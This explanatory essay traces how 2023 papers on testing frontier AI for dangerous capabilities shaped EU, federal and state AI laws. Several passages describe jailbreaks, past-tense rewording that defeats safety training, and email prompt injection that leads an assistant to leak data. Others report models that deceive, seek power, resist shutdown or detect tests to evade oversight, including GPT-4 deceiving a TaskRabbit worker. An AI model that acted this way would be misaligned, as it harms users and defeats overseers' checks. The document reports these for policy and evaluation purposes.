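# From the 2023 model evaluation proposals to frontier AI testing laws

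## What the 2023 papers proposed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train each model on a large amount of varied data, and a single model can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a virology paper. Since 2023, the European Union and several American states have written laws and bills about how developers should test these models for abilities that could enable severe harm. Two papers from 2023 contain early, detailed versions of the ideas in those laws and bills.

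In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous properties and let the results guide training, release and security. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) asked what governments would need to hold developers to safety standards of that sort. The papers have 21 and 24 authors, with seven in common. Some worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, companies that such rules would bind. Others came from universities and institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

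### Why test the model itself

Many existing and proposed AI rules at the time applied to particular uses. The draft EU AI Act, for instance, listed "high-risk" applications. Shevlane and colleagues thought this left a gap, because a model with dangerous enough capabilities could do great harm even in a setting that looked harmless. Anderljung and colleagues attributed the difficulty of regulating frontier models to three features: they can develop capabilities nobody planned, their safeguards can fail, and they can spread.

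Developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one. Its average error on the training task falls smoothly as they add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Some researchers had called these leaps a "mirage" created by scoring. If a test gives credit only for exactly right answers, steady improvement looks like a jump, while a measure with partial credit would show a gentle slope. Anderljung and colleagues replied that exactness often matters (a self-driving car crashes or it doesn't) and that nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure will predict the ability of interest. That reply seems good enough for the purpose of testing, where what matters is whether the developer can foresee the ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International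 AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, still find that developers often cannot.

A model's abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that a model solves harder problems when asked to reason step by step. Customers can connect it to search engines and calculators, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. A developer who tested only the bare model has not tested what it can do with these changes.

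Safeguards are the next weak point. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. An attacker can also hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email that make an AI assistant reading the inbox send out private data. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the skill needed to write a company newsletter can also be used to write propaganda. Safeguards have improved somewhat since 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on them succeed less often than before, though still at a relatively high rate, and that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past safety training.

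Building a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues cited LLaMa, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release generally a public good, but they wanted developers to withhold frontier models until they could show that release was safe. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, which is the clearest argument for testing early.

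None of this showed that the models of 2023 were dangerous on the scale at issue. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they did not appear to be, and based their argument on future models. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they could do tasks that typically need ten years' experience. The report also says that they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies were voluntarily doing roughly what the 2023 papers had recommended.

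### Two kinds of test

Shevlane and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean an empirical assessment of a model's properties. Developers already tested models for racial and gender bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for extreme risks as well, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something that would enable such harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to apply its capabilities harmfully.

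They listed nine capabilities to look for, and did not claim that the list was complete.

| Capability | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, evading detection, planting subtle bugs in code |
| Deception | Constructing believable falsehoods, predicting a lie's effect, impersonating a person |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting people's beliefs, even towards untruths; getting people to act unethically |
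| Political strategy | Planning for political influence in situations with many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons, or giving usable help in building new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans of many steps and adapting them to obstacles and unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Distinguishing training, testing and real use; having information about itself and its developer |
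| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its local environment, earning money, renting computers, copying out its own weights |

Most of the dangerous capabilities listed in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" are useful for attack or for influence. Situational awareness is included because a misaligned model could use it to evade human oversight. According to the paper, the worst cases would probably combine several capabilities, and a user or a hired helper could supply a missing one. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. A developer who wants to release such a model needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

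That evidence is hard to get. An alignment evaluation would look for signs such as the pursuit of goals that neither developer nor user supplied, power-seeking, resistance to being shut down, or collusion with other AI systems. But a chatbot's statement that it does not mind being switched off is poor evidence of whether it would resist if it could. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted to test models across a very wide range of situations, including some staged to tempt them into misbehaving, and eventually to examine their internal workings. They expected this half of the programme to be the harder one. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a similar evaluation of "controllability", meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. This is a broader category that covers everyday failures, such as invented facts and unintended toxic content, as well as deception of evaluators.

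Both kinds of test depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A weak prompt can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improved it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities, with carefully written prompts and access to tools, to avoid underestimating the model. Fine-tuning is another way to elicit a model's abilities.

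Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or automated systems search for vulnerabilities and opportunities for misuse. Unlike a benchmark, which sets the same tasks for every model, a red team can change its attack in response to what it finds, but its results are less consistent. Bengio and colleagues note that results vary with the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attempts, and that a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

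Some evaluations of this kind had been run or were in development when the papers came out. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 test, the model wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word.

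### From results to decisions

Shevlane and colleagues proposed putting test results into a written risk assessment that would inform decisions about training, release and security. They used the phrase "inform (or bind)", which leaves open whether developers would have to follow the assessment. This matters because a developer who only has to consider a bad result can still release the model.

Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier and smaller models and tries to forecast from them what the planned model will be able to do. Researchers then repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, the developer delays or pauses the run. It can then study the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. The paper also advises companies to avoid promising customers and investors a particular model on a particular date.

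Another assessment before release would determine whether the model is safe to deploy at all and with what guardrails. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for this testing, including the time that outsiders get. The developer would often release the model gradually, increasing its exposure as evidence accumulates. After release, the developer would watch for unexpected behaviour, design new tests in response, evaluate risky updates before launching them, and restrict or end the deployment if necessary. They thought even internal use could require prior tests, notably where a model writes code for AI researchers.

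Security is part of the same scheme because a model that fails its tests is also valuable to thieves. The paper identifies three sources of danger: staff and contractors, outsiders up to the level of nation states, and the model itself. It suggests controls including tight limits on the model's network access, a rule that two people must authorise any change to the infrastructure, and a way to disable the model's actions quickly.

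Anderljung and colleagues reached much the same sequence from the regulator's side, as four initial safety standards:

- Developers assess risk thoroughly, with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability.
- Independent experts scrutinise the model, particularly before release.
- A standard protocol ties deployment to the assessed risk, on a scale of four levels from no added restriction to no release.
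- Developers monitor new information after release, repeat the assessment and adjust the safeguards.

The 2023 papers proposed repeating a light version of the risk assessment, perhaps every three months, and recommended that developers keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. They also proposed measuring how much a model adds to the risk that exists without it, since a model that repeats easily found instructions for a weapon adds little.

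### Who does the testing

Evaluation results could come from the developer's own staff, outside researchers and auditors. Shevlane and colleagues consider the developer's own tests irreplaceable because its staff know the model's design and have deeper access than an outside interface gives. These staff could still work in a unit separate from the team that builds the model and report directly to the company's leaders. Outside researchers would explore the model freely or look for a specific property. Shevlane and colleagues define an auditor as an independent party that evaluates a model to judge, or help others judge, whether it is safe to release that model or train a new one.

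"Audit" has a different meaning elsewhere, which matters when reading the laws. Bengio and colleagues define it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. A reviewer can do that from documents and interviews, without testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) combines the two meanings. Its auditors would evaluate a developer's systems and practices against standards and verify the developer's safety claims, with secure access to non-public information. It is clearer to call someone who tests the model an external evaluator, and someone who checks whether a developer follows the law or its own published rules a compliance auditor.

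Anderljung and colleagues worried that shallow assessments by outsiders would create false assurance. They proposed that outsiders have experience with the newest models, access close to what real users will have, and enough time and money. Outsiders should also publish their results or send them to a regulator, while protecting trade secrets and details that could help others build something dangerous. Because developers keep changing models after release, outsiders also need a way to assess changes quickly before they take effect.

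### What governments would do

Shevlane and colleagues end with four steps policymakers could take. Policymakers could track the development of dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, perhaps through a formal reporting process. They could invest in outside evaluation, which hardly existed as a profession. They could mandate external audits for highly capable general-purpose systems, covering both the models and the developers' risk assessments. They could also build extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

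Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: standards, visibility and compliance. Developers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives would set standards through a continuing process, and these could become legal requirements as methods improve. Visibility means that regulators know what is going on inside the companies. The paper lists voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers who take safety-critical information to the authorities as ways to achieve this. Mandatory reports would also need protection, since a regulator's files on frontier models would be a target for spies.

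Compliance could begin with self-regulation and voluntary certification, which the paper described as useful but probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could also demand information, inspect sites, publicly name offenders, impose fines and, in egregious cases, bar a company from the market. These measures punish a breach after it has happened, whereas a licence requires a company to get permission beforehand.

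The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation might suggest. It supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. For the systems of 2023, it says, licensing could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. If those conditions were met, a government might license deployment, much as it lets a company sell a drug only after proper testing. It might also license development, because thieves can steal a model before release and because companies use models internally first. A development licence could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The United States already had precedents in its special certificates for experimental aircraft and its register of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

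"Frontier AI Regulation" also warned against premature rules. Early legislation could write immature methods into law, burden the wrong companies, and even slow research on AI safety. A regulator without enough experts would depend on the industry it supervises. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and governments could abuse the power to grant them. Yet the paper concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not impede immediate action. A government can follow both pieces of advice by starting with standards and reporting, then adding compulsory measures as the evidence and methods allow, which is broadly the order the paper suggested.

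### Limits the authors admitted

The proposals depended on evaluation methods that Anderljung and colleagues wrote were at an early stage. The methods, they said, lacked many desirable features, including standardisation and a strong connection between a test's result and whether the model had a dangerous capability. They were also unsure whether frontier models would keep needing huge resources. If millions of people could build one, rules aimed at a handful of developers would be much less useful.

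Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Some risks depend on the world around the model, and people will fail to foresee some routes to disaster. Capabilities that emerge suddenly make forecasts from smaller models less reliable. A model with situational awareness might behave well only while it is being tested. They also warned of overtrust, in which a good result could give a company a false sense of security and lead it to release a risky model.

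The paper warns that testing can itself do harm. Published results may show weapons programmes what is possible, and criminals can use the same techniques as evaluators to elicit dangerous abilities. Competitors who learn that they are behind may cut corners. Developers may also train models to pass the known tests, which the paper compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, so it suggests that evaluators keep some tests private.

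Of the concerns about the evaluation programme, the one that models behave differently under test has worsened most. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also describe a persistent gap between pre-release test results and behaviour after release. A law that makes release depend on test results is exposed to this weakness, but leaving the tests out would mean losing the best direct evidence available.

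### The proposals, one by one

A legislature can adopt some of these ideas without the others. Most of the ten ideas below appear in both papers. Licensing, whistleblower protection and the use of compute to define scope come from Anderljung and colleagues, although Shevlane and colleagues foresaw that a risky training run might one day need approval from an auditor or regulator.

1. Scope by compute. The rules apply to models above a set amount of training computation, with 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) as a possible figure.
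2. Capability tests. Developers test whether a model could do things that would enable severe harm.
3. Alignment tests. Developers test whether a model tends to act harmfully or against their intent.
4. Tests during training. Evaluation starts with smaller models before a training run and continues through it, and bad results can delay or stop the run.
5. External scrutiny. Independent experts test the model or audit the developer's risk assessment, with adequate access and time.
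6. Deployment tied to results. The assessed risk determines whether the developer releases the model, and with what safeguards.
7. Reporting. Developers send evaluation results, risk assessments and incidents to regulators, and share some of them with other developers, researchers or the public.
8. Whistleblower protection. The law protects people who bring safety-critical information to the authorities.
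9. Monitoring after release. Developers watch how the model behaves in use, repeat the risk assessment and change or withdraw the deployment when the risk has grown.
10. Licensing. A developer needs government permission to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one, once the evidence of large-scale risk justifies it.

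## How the laws were made and what ties them to the papers

Governments took up similar ideas within weeks. On 21 July 2023, about two weeks after "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

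### The American executive order

President Joe Biden made part of this compulsory on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where an existing statute allows it. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry's role in national defence, to make companies tell the government when they were working on the most advanced models and what their safety tests found. Many of the leading companies had already agreed to this over the summer, as GZERO Media (2023) pointed out, so the order largely turned existing promises into duties.

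A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which expands voluntary federal oversight of advanced models but does not require them to be licensed. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

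### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based it on product-safety law. The strict duties would apply to AI systems with risky uses, such as hiring or border control. In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Its lead committees approved that text on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June. Developers would have to find and reduce foreseeable risks, and the text listed model evaluation with independent experts as one way to check a model.

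Parliament then had to agree on a final version with the Commission and the Council, where the national governments sit. Negotiators made early progress on a tiered approach, with stricter rules for more powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy turned against it in November under pressure from their own AI companies. The best known were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

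France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at the start, as reported in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical sheets covering their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

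Germany, France and Italy based their plan on the view that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, according to the summary of their joint paper in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Six months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had argued nearly the reverse when they called for tests of the model itself. By their argument, the governments' plan had an obvious gap, because you can learn little about what a malicious user could do from a list of intended uses.

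The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The deal kept binding duties for the most capable models, including a duty to evaluate them. It also included the code that the three governments wanted, but as a way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties rather than as a replacement for them. The Act became law in 2024. Independent experts then led the drafting of the Code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and delivered the final text in July 2025. Most of the large Western developers signed. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

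### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, was one of its sponsors. In August Wiener accepted amendments, several of them in response to Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges, but kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine. He also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

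The version the legislature passed would still have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general and to be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

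Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made two main objections. The first was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The second was that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, with sensitive data or for critical decisions.

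The first objection, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, is a reason for a law to cover more models, while the second, about basic functions, is a reason to cover fewer. Senator Wiener's office made much the same point in its reply, which also called voluntary commitments "not enforceable". The second objection is close to the one that France, Germany and Italy had raised in Brussels. It is much stronger against a law about, say, discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on the use, than against a law about weapons, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot.

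Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, and asked for a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked him for protecting small entrepreneurs and academia rather than big tech, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity that left everyone less safe.

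Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to do the analysis. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished in June. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the result as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis". In his veto message, Newsom had said that almost exactly this was missing.

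The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It takes no position on any bill, but it weakens part of the case for the veto. On use, it treats the model as a proper subject of policy and describes how the evidence had changed in nine months. OpenAI had written that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model as a precaution. Google had reported that a model had reached its early-warning level for cyberattacks. The report partly supports Newsom on thresholds. It concludes that training computation works best as an easy first filter to find developers who may need closer scrutiny, and that lawmakers should not use it alone.

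The report's approach is "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on their expertise, but it should not simply take their word. The report cites the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had evidence of harm that the public lacked, though it adds that AI companies may have different motives. It recommends public disclosure, legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. None of its eight principles would stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed a test, whereas the 2023 papers tied release to the assessed risk.

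Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, at first a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report came out, he added requirements for frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. An interim version also required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

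### New York's two versions

New York's legislature had acted first, passing the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before California's experts published their final report. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Their version barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm, a ban that SB 53 never included.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not act until December, when she proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the wording of SB 53 and for a time treated this as her best offer, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors refused to go that far. In the final deal they won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, along with more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee AI. They lost the ban on unsafe releases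 and had to accept a test based on revenue, instead of computing cost, for deciding which companies the law covers. A well-funded start-up with an advanced model and few sales could therefore fall outside the law.

In the approval message that accompanied her signature on 19 December, Hochul wrote that the bill as passed would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That is a fair criticism of a ban that depends on whether a risk is "unreasonable", since a developer could not be sure in advance which risks would qualify. But the legislature could have defined the term, and the final deal instead removed the ban.

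Industry pressure is the other explanation. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), refers to millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology firms. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the result because matching California's law reduces the number of different rules companies must follow. Bores presented the bargain as proof that SB 53 was a first step rather than a limit on regulation.

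New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. Lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Hochul signed it on that understanding in December, and the amendments followed in March 2026. The amended law is quite different from the version she signed in December.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), the bill follows the California and New York laws in most respects but is the first in the country to require an annual independent audit. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

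OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI's representative told a Senate committee that the company preferred federal rules but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in setting a common direction. The lawmakers estimated that the three states hold about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so matching laws there could work much like a national standard.

The audit drew the main objection. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, argued that Illinois would require private auditors to make highly subjective safety judgements without national standards or certification to guide them. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, saw a different weakness. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, but a developer can follow a poor framework faithfully and still release a risky model.

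### Evidence that the papers mattered

This history doesn't show that lawmakers worked from the 2023 papers. For decades, people have tested drugs and aircraft before use, so a legislator could apply the idea to AI without reading either paper. Shared wording, people who worked on both the papers and the laws, or citations in official documents would be better evidence of a link.

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is closest to the papers in wording. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by examples of what it could do. Anderljung and colleagues give a similar list when they define a frontier model.

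| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, and nuclear and radiological ones |
| Cyberattacks | "Harnessing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" |
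| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive, personally tailored disinformation | No counterpart |

The wording "through means of deception" followed by "obfuscation" is much less likely to have arisen separately in the order and the paper than the mention of weapons and hacking, which two drafters could easily think of independently. Both documents also use a figure of 10^26 operations to identify the largest models.

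The match alone does not show who borrowed from whom, because the paper's wording above comes from its revision of 7 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order. Part of the resemblance also has an older source. Both definitions describe models trained, generally with self-supervision, on "broad data", a phrase that Anderljung and colleagues took from a 2021 Stanford paper on foundation models.

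The later texts have more people in common with the papers. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of "Model evaluation for extreme risks", chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code's chapter on safety and security. Markus Anderljung, who worked on both 2023 papers, was vice-chair of another. Anderljung, Bengio, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who each co-wrote at least one of the papers, reviewed the draft of California's expert report. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of that report, had given feedback on "Frontier AI Regulation" in 2023.

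The reviewers listed in Bommasani and colleagues also include people known for doubting claims of extreme risk, and being listed does not show that anyone took a reviewer's advice. The 145-item bibliography contains neither 2023 paper, but it does contain a 2024 paper on how developers should report to governments, whose authors include Anderljung, Hadfield and two others from the 2023 group. By 2025 the same people had produced newer work, which a careful drafter would naturally cite instead of the 2023 papers.

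Citations elsewhere are easier to trace. According to the *Annual Report 2023* (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung works, experts cited "Frontier AI Regulation" in testimony to both houses of Congress. One was Bengio, who testified to the Senate in July 2023, three months before the order. The interim international scientific report on AI safety also cited the paper, and the successor to that interim report supplied much of the California report's account of capabilities and risks. This is a documented link between the paper and Sacramento, though it conveyed mostly a description of the dangers and only to a small degree a proposal for law.

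When GovAI describes the paper's influence, it mentions these citations but not the executive order. An organisation reporting to its donors has a strong reason to claim such a success if it can.

### Other possible ancestors

The main rival to the papers as an influence on the order is the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president about its part in the drafting. His letter is openly hostile and he accuses the administration of censorship, but he cites reporting by Politico that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting duties. RAND's spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz adds that the order includes all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September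 2023.

This does not rule out the paper, because the matching words are in section 3. RAND and GovAI were also connected. One of GovAI's first research scholars went on to lead a major workstream at RAND, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Critics have seen improper influence in such ties. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, replied in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior staff. The shared funding makes it harder to treat RAND and GovAI as independent sources of the same idea.

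In January 2023, before either paper appeared, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Biden's order lists the framework among the steps the administration would build on. The framework could explain the order's general emphasis on testing, although its advice covers all kinds of AI.

Company policies better explain the state laws. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Each describes which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish such a document, and Bommasani and colleagues had pointed to these frameworks as a possible basis for industry consensus. But the policies and the papers have some common origins, since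 Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jade Leung of OpenAI co-wrote "Model evaluation for extreme risks".

The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leaders from many of the countries there agreed to work together on testing frontier models for national security and other risks, according to Linklaters' *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which was closer to what California would later require. GovAI also contributed, by writing memos to British officials and lending staff to the responsible department.

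The EU's AI Act would probably have contained some duty to test large models even without the two papers. Parliament's committees approved their text on model evaluation and independent experts about two weeks before "Model evaluation for extreme risks" came out. The papers could still have affected the autumn negotiations, when the focus moved to the most capable models, and GovAI reports that EU policymakers received its survey of experts on safety practices.

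### How strong the link is for each text

The best-documented borrowing is between legislatures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, traces SB 53's approach to the California report and says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Several of its writers had worked on the California report, but the laws support their account. SB 53 names the expert group in its findings, and Hochul's first offer was nearly a copy of SB 53.

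Even this connection is less direct than it looks. Bommasani and colleagues mention bills already pending in New York and Illinois in mid-2025, both of which included published safety protocols and annual outside audits. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill, later sponsored SB 315 in the House. The Illinois audit therefore goes back to a state bill older than SB 53, though much of the surrounding text follows California's model.

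In the table, "documented" means that a public record shows that people who wrote the 2023 papers took part, or that a text passed on material from the papers. It does not mean that drafters consulted the papers.

| Text | Influence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Plausible | Some authors worked for the companies involved, but the second paper was two weeks old |
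| Executive Order 14110 | Plausible, and likely for the definition | Near-identical phrase on evading human control; drafting help reported from RAND |
| EU AI Act | Plausible, for the final negotiations only | Parliament's text came before both papers |
| EU Code | Documented, through people | Bengio and Anderljung helped to lead the drafting |
| SB 1047 | Plausible | Similar proposals, and public support from Bengio; a different group sponsored the bill |
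| California report | Documented, through people | Four authors reviewed the draft; the bibliography has neither paper |
| SB 53 | Documented, but indirect | Draws on the California report |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Plausible | Shares the idea of blocking unsafe releases |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Indirect | Takes most of its wording from SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Indirect | Follows California and New York; the audit comes from an earlier Illinois bill |

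## Which models are covered: thresholds of computing power

A rule about testing during training has to apply before the model exists. In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that developers should be able to know in advance whether a planned model would be covered, since regulation might apply to development as well as release. Developers can know this if the definition is based on the data, the algorithms or the amount of computation (usually called "compute"), but not if it is based on what the finished model can do.

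Their example was a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which at the time would have cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. A compute threshold is simple and objective, and developers can apply it before training because they plan their compute carefully in advance. A company that can afford that much compute can probably also afford to comply. But better algorithms get more out of the same amount of compute, so a model just below a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous over time. The appendix suggests a formula that would lower the threshold as new models score better on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

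Anderljung and colleagues also consider regulating any model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. This threshold would keep up with the technology, but a regulator would have to judge which differences between two models matter, and a smaller model with a new algorithm or better data might be the riskier one. They found none of their options fully satisfying, and nearly all lawmakers chose the simplest one.

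### The lines lawmakers drew

Biden's executive order contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The second figure is lower because specialised biology models need far less computation. Both figures were provisional. The Commerce Department could replace them, and they lapsed when the order was revoked.

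The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the main American one, and it works differently. The AI Act's extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins.

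The developer can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also rule out contesting the presumption on the basis of safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

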